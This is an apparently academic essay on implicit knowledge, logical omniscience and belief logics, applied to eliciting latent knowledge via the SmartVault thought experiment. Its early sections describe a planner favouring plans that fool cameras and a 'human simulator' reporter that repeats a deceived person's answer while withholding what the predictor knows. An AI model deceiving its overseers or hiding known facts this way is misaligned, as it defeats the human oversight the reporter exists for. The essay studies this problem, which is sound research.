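# Implicit knowledge, logical omniscience and unperformed inference in neural networks

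## The predictor, the reporter and a theft that nobody inferred

Implicit knowledge is what a person or system knows only in the sense that it follows from other things they know. Someone who knows that the library shuts at noon on Wednesdays, and that today is Wednesday, can infer that it will be shut at two. People sometimes fail to make that inference and turn up at two anyway. Logicians and philosophers disagree about whether such a person knew the library was shut, partly because the case cannot arise in the simplest formal models of belief, where an agent believes every logical consequence of its beliefs. This idealisation is called logical omniscience.

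The same gap can occur in a neural network. The network may hold several pieces of information that together imply a further fact, while no part of its computation derives that fact. Such unperformed inferences matter for eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the AI safety research problem of how to train a system to state in ordinary language what a network knows. Any solution to ELK requires some view of what the network knows.

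### Networks, passes and written reasoning

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training runs the network on examples, measures the error in its outputs (the loss) and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. Nobody enters facts directly, so any information the network holds about the world is there because it helped reduce the loss or was a by-product of something that did.

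After training, a network's weights are fixed, but its activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input, differ from one input to the next. If some pattern in the activations varies reliably with a fact about the world, and later parts of the computation use that pattern, it is natural to say that the network represents the fact.

A forward pass is one run of the network from input to output, through a fixed number of layers. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer works from the results of the layer below. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) explains that information therefore travels at most L steps in one pass of L layers. A calculation that inherently needs more than L consecutive steps will not fit into a single pass.

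Language models get around the limit by writing. They produce text in tokens (words or fragments of words), with one forward pass for each token, and each pass can use the earlier tokens. A chain of thought is intermediate text that the model writes and then reads before it answers. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) compares it to working memory, since a long enough series of reasoning steps has to pass through the written text at some point. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) attribute particularly large improvements on complex problems in mathematics, software engineering and science to using extra computing power for intermediate steps.

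### The SmartVault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), written for the Alignment Research Center, illustrates the ELK problem with an imaginary building, the SmartVault, which guards a diamond. The building has many sensors and actuators. Its owner does not know how to operate the actuators well enough to stop a clever thief, so an AI system operates them instead.

The predictor, a trained network, is at the centre of that system. It takes what the camera has shown so far and a sequence of actions the vault might take, and predicts what the camera will show if the vault takes them. Another model, trained on people's judgements of such videos, scores how good the predicted future looks. A planner then searches for an action sequence with a high score. For simplicity, Christiano and colleagues suggest picturing a brute-force planner that tries every sequence and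 keeps the best. Many of the sequences are far too complicated for the owner to follow, so the owner judges the predicted result and not the steps that lead to it.

This arrangement selects for futures that look good on camera, so a plan that leaves a convincing fake on the pedestal scores as well as one that keeps the thief out. More cameras would help, but perhaps not enough against a planner that can search for ways around them. The Alignment Research Center argues in a post that no possible sensor would reveal some kinds of tampering. Its example is tiny machines that take apart the objects in the room and replace them with copies good enough to reproduce the result of almost any test.

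Christiano and colleagues propose to ask the predictor instead. They argue that if it correctly forecasts what a hacked camera will show after a long and intricate plan, it must somehow have taken the hacking into account. So they add a reporter, a second output component (a "head") that shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions in ordinary language. The owner can ask whether the diamond is still on the pedestal and, if the answer is no, drop the plan without needing to understand how the hack works.

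The hard part is training the reporter. People can supply correct answers only for situations they understand, such as when a weak AI runs the vault and any tampering is obvious. At least two quite different reporters would answer all such examples correctly.

The direct translator maps the predictor's internal state onto human concepts. To make this precise, Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor and the human each reason with a Bayes net, a set of variables with arrows showing which depend on which. They do not think real networks are this tidy, but they use the example as a test case that a good method should handle. The human's net might have a variable for where the diamond is, with values such as "inside the SmartVault" and "out of the country". The predictor's net might have a variable for every position (x, y, z), whose value is whatever occupies that position. The direct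 translator searches the positions for the diamond and sets the human's variable to match.

The human simulator takes only the video and the action sequence from the predictor and works out what a person would believe after seeing them. On easy cases the person would be right, so the human simulator is right too. When a plan deceives the person, the human simulator gives the deceived person's answer, so the planner is again rewarded for tampering. Both reporters fit the training data equally well if the labels are perfect, but the human simulator fits better if people sometimes label an example wrongly, because it copies their mistakes.

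*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) still uses both terms to explain the problem. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, generalise the human simulator to an "evaluation simulator", which reproduces the best guess of whatever grades the answers. They prove that perfect feedback during training does not rule out such a simulator. The proof covers training methods that do not favour one equally capable system over another, and it assumes that the grader makes mistakes somewhere outside the training conditions.

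### Four facts and a van

The argument from success works when a forecast depends on the hidden event, but we can describe a plan for which no forecast depends on it. The details below add to the original scenario.

Suppose the planner proposes a long action sequence, and that in processing it the predictor represents four facts about what will happen, in this order:

- (p1) A cart takes the pedestal insert, the removable top of the pedestal, to the workshop bay.
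- (p2) A clamp fixes the diamond to the insert, and stays shut throughout.
- (p3) Loaders put everything in the bay onto a van.
- (p4) The van leaves with an unauthorised driver.

The fifth fact is that a replica stands on the pedestal, so the vault camera shows something that looks exactly like the diamond.

Suppose the predictor also forecasts the SmartVault's sensors other than the camera. It needs p1 to forecast a counter on the corridor track, which registers the cart, and p2 to forecast a strain gauge in the clamp. It needs p3 to forecast a floor scale in the bay, which will drop to zero, and p4 to forecast the badge reader at the gate, which will log no valid badge. No sensor depends on all four facts together. There is no camera in the van and no tracking tag on the stone.

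The theft can be inferred in three steps. Premises p1 and p2 imply that the diamond is in the bay. That and p3 imply that the diamond is on the van. That and p4 imply that the diamond leaves with someone who has no right to take it, so it is stolen. Each step is trivial for a person who considers the facts together.

The replica does not reveal the theft. Suppose the owner often puts one out while the real diamond is at the workshop for cleaning. A direct translator that has only the fifth fact can correctly report that the object on the pedestal is not the diamond, but this will not alarm the owner, who has heard it before. The owner needs to know whether someone has stolen the diamond. A human simulator would most likely say no, because it answers as a person would after seeing what looks like a diamond on a pedestal and some routine workshop traffic.

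What a good reporter should say depends on what went on inside the predictor, and there are three versions of the story.

In the computed version, the predictor took all three steps. Its activations represent both the diamond being on the van and the theft, even though it needed neither to predict the sensor readings. This is the ordinary ELK problem of how to train a reporter to pass on a conclusion that is in the network but that the human simulator would leave out. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* is concerned with this kind of case when it says earlier experiments suggest that relevant knowledge is often present in a model before its outputs reliably express it.

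In the unchained version, the predictor represents p1 to p4 but never combines them. One part of the activations encodes the cart's route and feeds the forecast for the track counter, another encodes the state of the clamp and feeds the forecast for the strain gauge, and so on. Nothing in the computation represents the diamond as being in the bay, on the van or in a thief's hands. A large network has dozens of layers, easily enough for the three missing steps, so lack of room need not be why they are missing. The forecasts are correct without them, and Christiano and colleagues remark, in a different context, that a predictor needs no further reasoning once it has its predicted video.

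A good predictor might not look like this. Some sensor probably does depend on the diamond's location under other plans, and a network trained on those plans might have learned to track the diamond wherever it goes, which would make this the computed version of the story. That seems a fair objection to treating the unchained version as typical, but it does not rule the case out. Experiments would have to determine how often networks leave such facts uncombined.

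In the unchained version, a reporter that says nothing about the theft has withheld knowledge if the predictor knows that someone will steal the diamond, but not otherwise. The diamond is gone in both cases, and the description of the direct translator doesn't settle which one applies. Christiano and colleagues count running through every position to find the diamond as translation, even though it is a small computation that the predictor did not perform. Combining four facts in three steps is also a small computation, and it is not obvious where translation stops and reasoning begins.

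In the atoms-only version, the predictor has no variable for a cart, a clamp, a van or a diamond. It simulates the positions and motions of atoms and computes every sensor reading from them. (Christiano and colleagues work through a small case of this kind in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules.) This predictor does not even represent p1 to p4 as separate facts, but unlike the predictor in the unchained version, it has tracked the diamond's carbon atoms all the way out of the gate. The question is whether a complete record of the atoms amounts to knowledge of a theft when nothing in the network groups those atoms into a diamond.

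The diamond ends up in the same van in all three versions, so an owner who relies on the reporter to veto bad plans wants a veto every time. If the reporter may pass over a theft that the predictor never inferred, a plan that leads to such a theft can score as well as one that protects the diamond, and a planner that tries enough sequences may well come across one. If the reporter must state the theft, it has to take the three steps itself or get something else to take them, and the owner then relies on that reasoning as well as on the predictor. This requirement is also hard to limit, because although four facts have few interesting consequences, a large network's information has more than anyone could derive. A third possible reply is that the predictor has not worked out whether there is a theft, but this helps the owner only if the reporter can detect that something remains to be worked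 out.

Recent formal work on ELK mostly sets these cases aside. Friedl and colleagues count an answer as honest when it is the most probable one according to the agent's own model of the world, given its observations. They also assume that the agent's model has the same variables as the true description of the environment, which excludes the atoms-only version. In a footnote they mention that one agent might get more out of a given model than another, for instance because it has more computing power, but they assume that all agents make optimal use of their models. Such an agent cannot hold p1 to p4 and miss the theft, so this assumption excludes the unchained version too.

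## Logical omniscience: the agent who believes every consequence

The assumption that agents make optimal use of their information is much older than ELK. In the logic of belief, it dates to 1962, when the logician Jaakko Hintikka published the analysis of knowledge and belief that most later work builds on.

### Belief as truth in every open world

Hintikka starts from a space of possible worlds, which are complete ways things could be. Someone who doesn't know whether it is raining leaves open some worlds with rain and some without. If they look out of the window and see rain, they rule out the worlds without rain. On this analysis, an agent believes p exactly when p is true in every world compatible with its beliefs. Knowledge is defined the same way, using the worlds compatible with what the agent knows.

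Call the set of worlds the agent leaves open W. Logical omniscience then follows in a few lines:

- A logical truth holds in every possible world, so it holds in every world in W, and the agent believes it.
- Suppose the agent believes some premises that together entail q. Every world in W makes all the premises true, and no possible world makes them all true and q false. So q is true throughout W, and the agent believes q.
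- Logically equivalent sentences are true in exactly the same worlds, so the agent believes both or neither.

The proof holds however long the derivation of q is and however little time the agent has had. *Resource-bounded inference with three-valued neighborhood semantics* (Klassen, 2015) adds the converse for a simplified version without beliefs about beliefs, where believing a set of sentences guarantees belief in a further sentence only if the set entails it. The agent's reasoning power is therefore exactly that of classical logic.

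To apply this to the SmartVault, we need some linking rules as well as p1 to p4, because there is no logical contradiction in a clamped diamond that stays behind when the insert moves. Two will do:

- (r1) Whatever a closed clamp fixes to an object goes where the object goes.
- (r2) An unauthorised driver who leaves with the diamond on board has stolen it.

A predictor that forecasts strain gauge readings on moving loads plausibly has something like r1. r2 is less useful for those forecasts. It is closer to a definition of theft, and the owner could supply it.

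An agent that believes all six sentences leaves open only worlds in which all six are true, and in each of those worlds someone steals the diamond. So the agent believes in the theft as soon as it believes the six sentences, with none of the three inference steps left to take. The predictor takes those steps in the computed version of the story and never combines the facts in the unchained version, but both versions have the same W and so count as the same state of belief. Hintikka's analysis implies that the unchained predictor believes in the theft, but only because the analysis cannot represent the difference between the two versions.

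### Certainty about every theorem

The problem also arises for degrees of belief. Standard Bayesian theory requires an agent's credences, which are degrees of belief between 0 and 1, to be coherent, meaning that they obey the axioms of probability. One axiom assigns probability 1 to every logical truth. If credences attach to sets of possible worlds, every truth of arithmetic also gets probability 1, because it is true in every possible world.

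Suppose someone offers £10 for correctly saying whether 8,633 is prime. A person with a credence of one half expects to win £5 by guessing and £10 with a calculator, so it makes sense to pay up to £5 to borrow one. But 8,633 is 89 × 97 in every possible world, so a coherent agent is already certain that it is not prime and would pay nothing for the calculator. Elga and Rayo (2021), in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, make the point with Dr Watson, who has seconds to solve a hard logic problem before a bomb goes off and can see the answer by glancing at a note. It is plainly reasonable for him to look, yet standard theory cannot explain why, because according to that theory, he is certain of the answer from the start.

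A coherent predictor that is slightly uncertain about the premises must still give the theft a high credence. If it gives each of the six sentences a credence of 0.99, the probability that at least one is false is at most 6 × 0.01, or 0.06, so it must give the theft a credence of at least 0.94.

One might hope to relax the axioms and demand only that an agent respect obvious entailments, in the sense that its credence never falls in passing from a sentence to an obvious consequence. Elga and Rayo show that this concedes almost nothing. Let A1 be the conjunction of all six sentences. A2 puts "the diamond is in the bay" in place of p1, p2 and r1. A3 puts "the diamond is on the van" in place of that and p3, and A4 is the theft. Each sentence obviously entails the next, so the credences satisfy

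q(A1) ≤ q(A2) ≤ q(A3) ≤ q(A4),

and the theft gets at least as much credence as the six sentences together. The same argument works for a proof with a thousand easy steps and a conclusion that nobody would have guessed. As long as one credence function represents the whole agent, respecting every easy inference means respecting all the hard ones built out of them.

### Defences of the idealisation

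The simplest defence of logical omniscience is that all models idealise. Jago (2006), in *Hintikka and Cresswell on Logical Omniscience*, accepts that Hintikka's logic has applications in which the assumption does no harm, and that it can describe reasoners without human limits. But here the idealisation removes what is being studied. Klassen quotes the philosopher Robert Stalnaker's 1991 remark that any kind of computation is "unintelligible as an activity of a deductively omniscient agent". Such an agent would have no reason to write out a proof or run a search. A neural network only computes, so an account of its beliefs on which computing could never add anything seems a poor fit.

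Hintikka's own defence in 1962 was closer to treating omniscience as a norm. If you show someone, by an argument they would accept, that q follows from what they say they know, it would be irrational, or in his word "indefensible", for them to keep saying that they do not know whether q. That seems right about what they should say after hearing the argument, but it doesn't show that they already knew q.

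Jago adds that the norm does not match the logic. Some sentences are too long for anyone to read, so no argument from them would persuade anyone, even though the entailments hold. If Hintikka requires only a proof of q from the premises, and no longer requires that the person would accept the argument, the defence becomes circular. It then says that the agent knows q because q is provable from what the agent knows, which is the claim it was meant to support.

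The norm applies even less to the predictor, because its training scores only its forecasts of sensor readings. The owner can reasonably want somebody to infer the theft, but that isn't evidence that the predictor has inferred it.

In the same book Hintikka mentioned another reading, which Klassen notes he did not favour. On this reading, the formal operator stands for what follows from the agent's knowledge, not for the knowledge itself. Omniscience is then no longer a problem, because the consequences of what someone knows include the consequences of those consequences. The theft also follows from what the predictor knows, in both the computed and the unchained versions. Hector Levesque adopted this reading in his 1984 logic under the name "implicit belief". But it does not distinguish the consequences the agent has actually drawn from the rest, so we need a further notion for that.

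### Impossible worlds

Another response keeps the definition of belief but changes what counts as a world. In *Impossible possible worlds vindicated* (1989, first published in 1975), Hintikka responds to the objection that his analysis makes everyone omniscient. As Jago reconstructs his answer, the worlds an agent leaves open need not all be logically possible. People who have not worked out all the consequences of what they know may have to consider options that contain a hidden contradiction. If even one open world makes the premises true and q false, the agent does not believe q, and the closure proof fails.

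Hintikka wanted worlds whose contradictions are hard to spot, and found them in the "urn models" of the logician Veikko Rantala. To evaluate a sentence in such a model, one draws an individual from an urn for each nested "everyone" or "someone". In a normal world all the individuals are available at every draw, but in a deviant world some disappear between draws.

In an example adapted from Jago, Ann knows herself and Bob, while Bob knows only himself. "Everyone knows someone who knows everyone" is false, because the only person Bob knows is himself, and he does not know Ann. But if Ann is missing at the third draw, the last "everyone" covers only Bob, and the sentence is true. An agent that can handle only two draws cannot tell this world from a normal one, so it may treat the world as possible.

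This limits the wrong thing for our purposes. Jago points out that agents in urn models still know every consequence that depends only on "and", "or", "not" and "if". The theft is such a consequence if we write r1 as "if the insert goes to the bay and the clamp holds the diamond to it, the diamond is in the bay" and treat the other steps in the same way. No draws are then needed, so even the least competent agent immediately believes in the theft.

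Rantala's later worlds, from 1982, go to the other extreme by giving every sentence an arbitrary truth value, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impossible Worlds* (2009). "p and q" can then be true where p is false. An agent can believe the six sentences without believing in the theft, but it can also believe "p1 and p2" without believing p1. Any list of sentences can be an agent's beliefs, because we can give the agent one open world in which exactly those sentences are true. *Impossible Worlds* raises the worry that using such worlds is no real progress over simply listing the agent's beliefs. To model the unchained predictor this way, we would have to decide beforehand whether the theft belongs on the list.

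In intermediate versions, the impossible worlds obey a logic weaker than classical logic. The agent believes everything that follows from its beliefs in that weaker logic, which is still more than a finite agent could work out. Other repairs involve counting steps of reasoning.

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz raises a different complaint in his blog post *Logical omniscience*. He imagines making a chess move that lets his opponent checkmate him in two. If his mistake was to leave open an impossible situation in which the move was safe, what was that situation like? Perhaps the opponent's bishop could not move, or its move was no threat, but he finds no such answer plausible. The same goes for the unchained predictor. It has no representation of where the diamond ends up, rather than a representation of a strange world where the insert moves, the clamp holds and the diamond stays put.

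### Information without access

Schwarz argues that the chess player has the relevant knowledge but fails to access it. If someone explained the checkmate move by move, the player would already know each step.

This is close to Stalnaker's view, on which having a belief means having information, and information rules out possibilities. A truth of arithmetic rules out no possibilities, so in that sense nobody lacks it. Someone who cannot say whether 8,633 is prime may not know which fact the sentence expresses, just as someone in a T-shirt may know how warm it is without knowing the temperature in Fahrenheit. Or they may have all the information but be unable to access it in the form the question requires. The first explanation does not help with the predictor, which need not use sentences to forecast the reading on a floor scale, but the second might.

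Stalnaker and David Lewis developed it in the 1980s into the idea of fragmentation. A fragmented agent has several belief states, each coherent, and different ones guide it on different occasions. Elga and Rayo's example is a crossword clue that asks for an English word ending in MT. Two people both know the word "dreamt" and can spell it, and both would say yes if asked whether it ends in MT, but only one of them can fill in the blanks. To describe the difference, Elga and Rayo use an access table, which pairs each type of situation with the information available in it. For the unchained predictor the table might look like this:

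| Sensor to forecast | Information available | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Track counter | p1: the insert goes to the bay | Whether the diamond is on the insert |
| Strain gauge | p2: the clamp holds the diamond to the insert | Where the insert is |
| Floor scale | p3: everything in the bay goes onto the van | Whether the diamond is in the bay |
| Badge reader | p4: the van leaves with an unauthorised driver | Whether the diamond is on the van |

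Each row alone leaves open some worlds in which the diamond is safe, but the rows and the linking rules together rule out all of them.

*Towards Tractable Inference for Resource-Bounded Agents* (Klassen, McIlraith and Levesque, 2015) describes a formal counterpart that replaces the single set W with a collection of sets of worlds. The agent believes p if p is true throughout at least one set in the collection. If p is true throughout one set and "if p then q" throughout another, the agent need not believe q or "p and q". It still believes everything that follows from any one set, including every logical truth. So this kind of fragmentation explains why an agent fails to combine pieces of information, as in the theft case, but not why it misses a remote consequence of a single piece.

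It is less clear what a fragmented agent believes overall. Elga and Rayo reject the rule that the agent is confident of anything that at least one row makes likely, since the stuck puzzler would then be confident both that "dreamt" is a word and that it isn't. Requiring every row to agree would be too strict, because the puzzler surely believes that "dreamt" is a word. They suggest attributing whatever beliefs best predict the agent's dispositions. Under either rule about rows, the predictor does not believe in the theft, because no row contains it. The dispositional test gives no clear answer, at least for the plan as described, since a belief in the theft would not change the sensor forecasts.

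Elga and Rayo also treat thinking as something an agent does when it expects a benefit. As Watson attends to one part of a complicated formula after another, each bit of logical information becomes available in every row, until he sees that the whole formula is contradictory. He does this because money is at stake. A network does not weigh up what to think about in this way, but training puts it under comparable pressure. Combining p1 to p4 would not improve any forecast here, so a predictor that does not combine them need not be reasoning badly by the standard of its task.

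In a companion paper, *Fragmentation and information access*, Elga and Rayo (2019) argue that to account for what someone does, we must specify both the information they possess and the conditions under which they can access it. If a predictor possesses a piece of information whenever its rows and linking rules jointly rule out the alternatives, the unchained predictor possesses the information that there will be a theft, but it cannot use it for any of its forecasts. Whether it knows about the theft then depends on whether knowledge requires access, and for what purpose.

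Schwarz thinks fragmentation is still too crude. People can usually put two or three relevant facts together and act on the result, but not seven or eight, and he knows of no fragmentation model that accounts for this. He also points out that the main difficulty may be converting information from its stored format into the one needed, rather than combining facts. The predictor could easily have this problem. It might encode the cart's route as a series of times along the track and the clamp's state as a force, and the table above would not show how much computation it takes to get from those to a diamond's location.

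## Explicit and implicit belief in logic

Since the 1980s, logicians have tried to use two kinds of belief to separate the consequences an agent has drawn from those it has not. Levesque (1984), in *A Logic of Implicit and Explicit Belief*, wanted a notion of belief suited to knowledge bases, the stores of sentences that some AI programs reason from. On his account, an agent explicitly believes what it actively holds to be true, and implicitly believes whatever follows from that. His logic uses the operator B for explicit belief and L for implicit belief, so B(p) means that the agent explicitly believes p.

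### Levesque's situations

L works like Hintikka's operator, so implicit belief is still logically omniscient. For B, Levesque replaced possible worlds with situations. A possible world makes every sentence either true or false, but a situation can support the truth of a sentence, its falsity, neither or both. A situation confined to the corridor might support neither the truth nor the falsity of a sentence about the gate. An incoherent situation might support both the truth and the falsity of "the cart is moving".

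Each situation starts with some support for the simple sentences, and these rules extend it to the others:

- A situation supports the truth of "not p" if it supports the falsity of p, and the falsity of "not p" if it supports the truth of p.
- It supports the truth of "p and q" if it supports the truth of both parts, and the falsity of "p and q" if it supports the falsity of at least one.
- It supports the truth of "p or q" if it supports the truth of at least one part, and the falsity of "p or q" if it supports the falsity of both.
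- "If p then q" is short for "not p, or q".

Let S be the set of situations the agent leaves open. A possible world agrees with a situation if it makes true whatever the situation supports as true, and false whatever the situation supports as false. Let W be the set of worlds that agree with at least one situation in S. Then:

- B(p) holds if every situation in S supports the truth of p.
- L(p) holds if p is true in every world in W.

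A model with two situations is enough to show how B differs from L. Suppose p and q are the only simple sentences.

| Situation | p | q | if p then q |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | true | true | true |
| s2 | true and false | neither | true |

Both situations support p and "if p then q", so the agent explicitly believes these two sentences. It doesn't explicitly believe q, because s2 does not support q. s2 supports the conditional only because it supports the falsity of p, which is enough for "not p, or q". But L(q) holds, because the only possible world that agrees with s1 makes q true, and no possible world agrees with s2, since none makes p both true and false.

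If an agent explicitly believes p and "not p, or q", it also explicitly believes "q, or else p is both true and false", because any situation that supports the first two must support either q or both p and "not p". Classical logic rules out the second alternative and leaves q. Levesque's logic of explicit belief doesn't rule it out, so the agent need not explicitly believe q.

Explicit belief in one sentence guarantees explicit belief in another exactly when every situation that supports the first supports the second. Sedlár and Vigiani, in *Relevant Reasoning and Implicit Beliefs*, identify this relation as first-degree entailment, a fragment of relevance logic. Relevance logics allow one sentence to entail another only if the two share subject matter. An agent that explicitly believes p1 and p2 therefore believes "p1 and p2", and it believes "p1, or it is raining in Lima", which shares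 p1 with its premise. It need not believe "it is raining in Lima or it isn't", and believing a contradiction does not commit it to believing everything.

Levesque also wanted a logic that a computer could use efficiently. His result concerns sentences in conjunctive normal form, which consist of clauses joined by "and". Each clause consists of simple sentences or their negations joined by "or". If φ and ψ are both in this form, explicit belief in φ guarantees explicit belief in ψ exactly when every clause of ψ contains some whole clause of φ. This condition is sufficient because a situation that supports a clause also supports any clause containing it. To see that it is necessary, suppose some clause of ψ contains no whole clause of φ. Then every clause of φ has at least one part that this clause of ψ lacks. The situation that supports exactly those parts supports φ but not ψ, and the logic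 allows this situation even if it is incoherent.

A program can therefore decide this by comparing clauses in pairs, in time at most proportional to the length of φ times the length of ψ. Every known method for deciding classical entailment between such sentences takes exponential time in the worst case. The faster time is not guaranteed for sentences in other forms, because rewriting them as clauses can make them exponentially longer.

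### A theft that the premises do not guarantee

Levesque's original logic has no words for "every" and "some", one of several objections listed in *Levesque – belief and awareness* (1994). So instead of the general rules r1 and r2, we can use what they say about this diamond. The predictor's information then consists of p1, p2, p3 and p4, each a clause on its own, and three rules:

- (c1) not p1, or not p2, or the diamond is in the bay.
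- (c2) the diamond is not in the bay, or not p3, or it is on the van.
- (c3) the diamond is not on the van, or not p4, or someone has stolen it.

"Someone has stolen it" is a one-part clause that does not contain any of the seven clauses in full, so explicit belief in all seven does not guarantee explicit belief in the theft. Under L, belief in the seven clauses does guarantee belief in the theft, because they classically entail it.

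The predictor implicitly believes in the theft in both the computed and unchained versions. Every situation in S supports the theft in the computed version, but at least one does not in the unchained version. Hintikka's analysis could not represent this distinction.

The problem is that this one situation has to be incoherent. For example, it could support the truth of p1 to p4, but also the falsity of p1, of "the diamond is in the bay" and of "the diamond is on the van", and support nothing about a theft. Supporting the falsity of p1 is enough for it to support c1, and the other two falsities are enough for c2 and c3. But in this situation the cart both takes the insert to the bay and doesn't. The incoherence could be somewhere else, but a coherent situation that supports all seven clauses also supports the theft. So the logic models a predictor that has failed to draw a conclusion as one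 that leaves open an impossible state of affairs. Nothing in the story suggests that the predictor does this, and it treats p1 as simply true when it forecasts the track counter. Schwarz's complaint about impossible worlds applies here too.

Even if situations are only a device for working out which inferences an agent makes without effort, and we needn't ask what they are like, the device picks out the wrong inferences for the unchained predictor. By definition, that predictor never puts p1 to p4 together. But in Levesque's logic, an agent that explicitly believes several sentences also explicitly believes their conjunction, so B commits the predictor to "p1 and p2 and p3 and p4". According to the logic, it has combined the facts and failed only to apply the rules.

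The verdict also depends on how we interpret "if". Sedlár and Vigiani consider "not p, or q" an unsatisfactory treatment of conditional beliefs, and extend Levesque's framework with relevance logics that have their own conditional. They leave the choice of logic to the user, but name two strong ones, E and R, as obvious candidates. In both, p and "if p then q" do entail q. If we write c1 to c3 with that conditional, the unchained predictor explicitly believes in the theft after all. It's hard to see what fact about a trained network we could use to decide which "if" its linking rules contain.

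### Explicit belief as implicit belief plus awareness

Fagin and Halpern (1985), in *Belief, Awareness, and Limited Reasoning*, proposed a logic that does without incoherent situations. It keeps Hintikka's possible worlds and adds, for each world, a set of sentences that the agent is aware of there. If A(p) means that the agent is aware of p, explicit belief is defined as

B(p) = L(p) and A(p).

As in Hintikka's analysis, the predictor implicitly believes that someone has stolen the diamond. It also believes this explicitly if the sentence "someone has stolen the diamond" is in its awareness set. We can include the sentence for the computed version of the predictor and omit it for the unchained version, without positing contradictory situations such as a cart that both moves and stays still.

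But the basic definition puts no restriction on the awareness set, so it can be any list of sentences. The worry about impossible worlds with arbitrary truth values therefore returns. This is to be expected, because Thijsse proved the awareness approach equivalent to one that uses possible and impossible worlds, as Giordani notes in *A suitable semantics for implicit and explicit belief*.

Restrictions on the list make the logic more informative, but they can change which beliefs count as explicit. It seems natural to require that an agent aware of a sentence is also aware of its parts. Giordani points out that explicit belief is then closed under implication. An agent that explicitly believes "if p then q" is aware of that sentence, so it is also aware of q. If it also believes p, it implicitly believes q, and so by definition it explicitly believes q. Under this restriction, if the predictor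 explicitly believes c1 to c3, it also explicitly believes in the theft without taking any steps.

In *A Computationally Grounded Logic of Awareness*, Lorini and Song (2022) distinguish two ideas of awareness that give different results here. One is about vocabulary, where an agent is aware of a sentence if the agent is thinking in terms of all the simple sentences in it. Explicit belief then extends to every consequence the agent has the vocabulary for. A predictor that has "the diamond is on the van" in its vocabulary but no notion of stealing would explicitly believe that the diamond is on the van, but would have no explicit belief that anyone has stolen it. This kind of ignorance is plausible, but it differs from that of the unchained predictor, which has missed the first step as well as the last.

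The other idea defines awareness by access, so that an agent is aware of a fact if it can tell instantly, without any computation, whether the fact is true. This gives the expected answer, because the theft is three steps away. But an agent that can instantly tell that a sentence is true seems already to believe it explicitly, so awareness alone now does most of what the definition was supposed to do.

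Giordani's main objection is that the definition rules out wondering. Suppose someone accepts the axioms of second-order arithmetic and wonders whether a certain sentence, which happens to be a theorem, follows from them. They are aware of the sentence, and it follows from what they believe, so by the definition they already believe it explicitly, even though they are unsure of it and are still trying to prove it. The definition would be convenient for the SmartVault because, if asking about the theft makes the predictor aware of the sentence, asking is enough to turn the implicit belief into an explicit one without any computation.

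He also gives the example of Frege, who accepted an axiom, Law V, that turned out to imply a contradiction. If we require an agent's implicit beliefs to be consistent, Frege cannot have explicitly believed Law V. If we drop the requirement, Frege explicitly believed every contradiction he was aware of. Neither conclusion seems right about Frege, who believed the axiom until he learned of the contradiction.

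Another problem is that implicit beliefs should follow from explicit ones, but awareness logic doesn't require this. Giordani proves that for any simple sentence outside the awareness set, there is a model in which the agent implicitly believes it, whatever the agent explicitly believes. We could describe a predictor that implicitly believes in a theft without explicitly believing any of p1 to p4, by choosing worlds that all contain a theft. Giordani instead starts from a database of the propositions the agent holds true. Explicit beliefs are the entries in the database, and implicit beliefs are the consequences of all the entries together.

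### Belief bases

Lorini (2018), in *In Praise of Belief Bases*, develops the same idea for several agents at once. Each agent has a belief base, which is a set of sentences that need not include their consequences. The definitions are:

- B(p) holds if p is one of the sentences in the base.
- L(p) holds if p is true in every state that satisfies the whole base and also fits the common ground, the information that all the agents share.

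We now derive the set of open possibilities from the base, instead of assuming it, as in Hintikka's analysis and awareness logic. Lorini considers this important for designing robots and conversational agents, because an engineer can specify a base but would not know where to get a set of possible worlds.

Lorini and Song give an example similar to the theft. An agent's belief base contains two facts and two rules, from which a further sentence follows in two steps. The sentence occurs in one of the rules, so the agent has it in its vocabulary and, on their account, is thinking about it. The agent believes the sentence implicitly but not explicitly, because it has not yet made the inference. In their logic, implicit belief and awareness together are not enough for explicit belief, so the agent can still wonder whether the sentence is true.

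The unchained predictor fits this description if its base contains p1 to p4 and c1 to c3. It implicitly believes that the diamond is stolen, but it does not explicitly believe that the diamond is in the bay, on the van or stolen. In the computed version, the base also contains these three propositions. Adding them changes the predictor's explicit beliefs but not its implicit ones, because the new entries already followed from the old ones. The predictor does not have to explicitly believe "p1 and p2", because Lorini's explicit beliefs, unlike Levesque's, do not automatically extend to conjunctions.

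The common ground can also hold a rule that the owner supplies. Lorini and Song describe two autonomous vehicles that share their traffic rules, such as that a vehicle must stop at a red light. When the system designer announces a new rule, it changes what follows from each vehicle's information but leaves the vehicle's base unchanged. Suppose the predictor does not need c3. If the owner adds c3 to the common ground, the predictor implicitly believes that the diamond is being stolen. Without c3, it implicitly believes only that the diamond is on a van that leaves with an unauthorised driver. So whether a fact is implicit in a network can depend on rules that are not in the network, and a claim about what a network implicitly believes should specify the background rules that the claim assumes.

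Belief bases are very fine-grained. A base can contain "p1 and p2" without containing either "p2 and p1" or p1 on its own. These differences are real in a program that stores sentences, but it is less clear what they would be in a network.

Inconsistency seems to me a more serious difficulty for applying L to networks, and it is easy to state.

If a base is inconsistent, no state satisfies it, so the agent implicitly believes every sentence, including both that someone stole the diamond and that nobody did. Lorini's logic assumes that bases are consistent, but training does not guarantee that a large network's information is. A single conflict about something unrelated to the vault would make L useless. One could count only the consequences of consistent parts of the base, but different parts may have opposite consequences.

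### What could serve as a network's base

A programmer can print out the belief base of a system that stores sentences, but a neural network has weights and activations, and nobody has marked any of them as entries. To apply the distinction to a network, we need a rule for which facts count as in the base, and there are at least three candidates.

The most permissive rule counts a fact as in the base if it is decodable from the activations, meaning that a separate program, called a probe, can learn to read it off them. How much this lets in depends on the probe. A powerful enough probe could read off p1 to p4 and infer the theft itself, so it is tempting to allow only very simple ones. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a fixed weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. But suppose the activations encode each of p1 to p4 as 1 if it is true and 0 if it is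 false, and that in the plans we test, a theft occurs exactly when all four are true. Then the rule

p1 + p2 + p3 + p4 > 3.5

detects every theft. Even a linear probe would therefore put the theft in the unchained predictor's base, although the predictor never combined the four facts.

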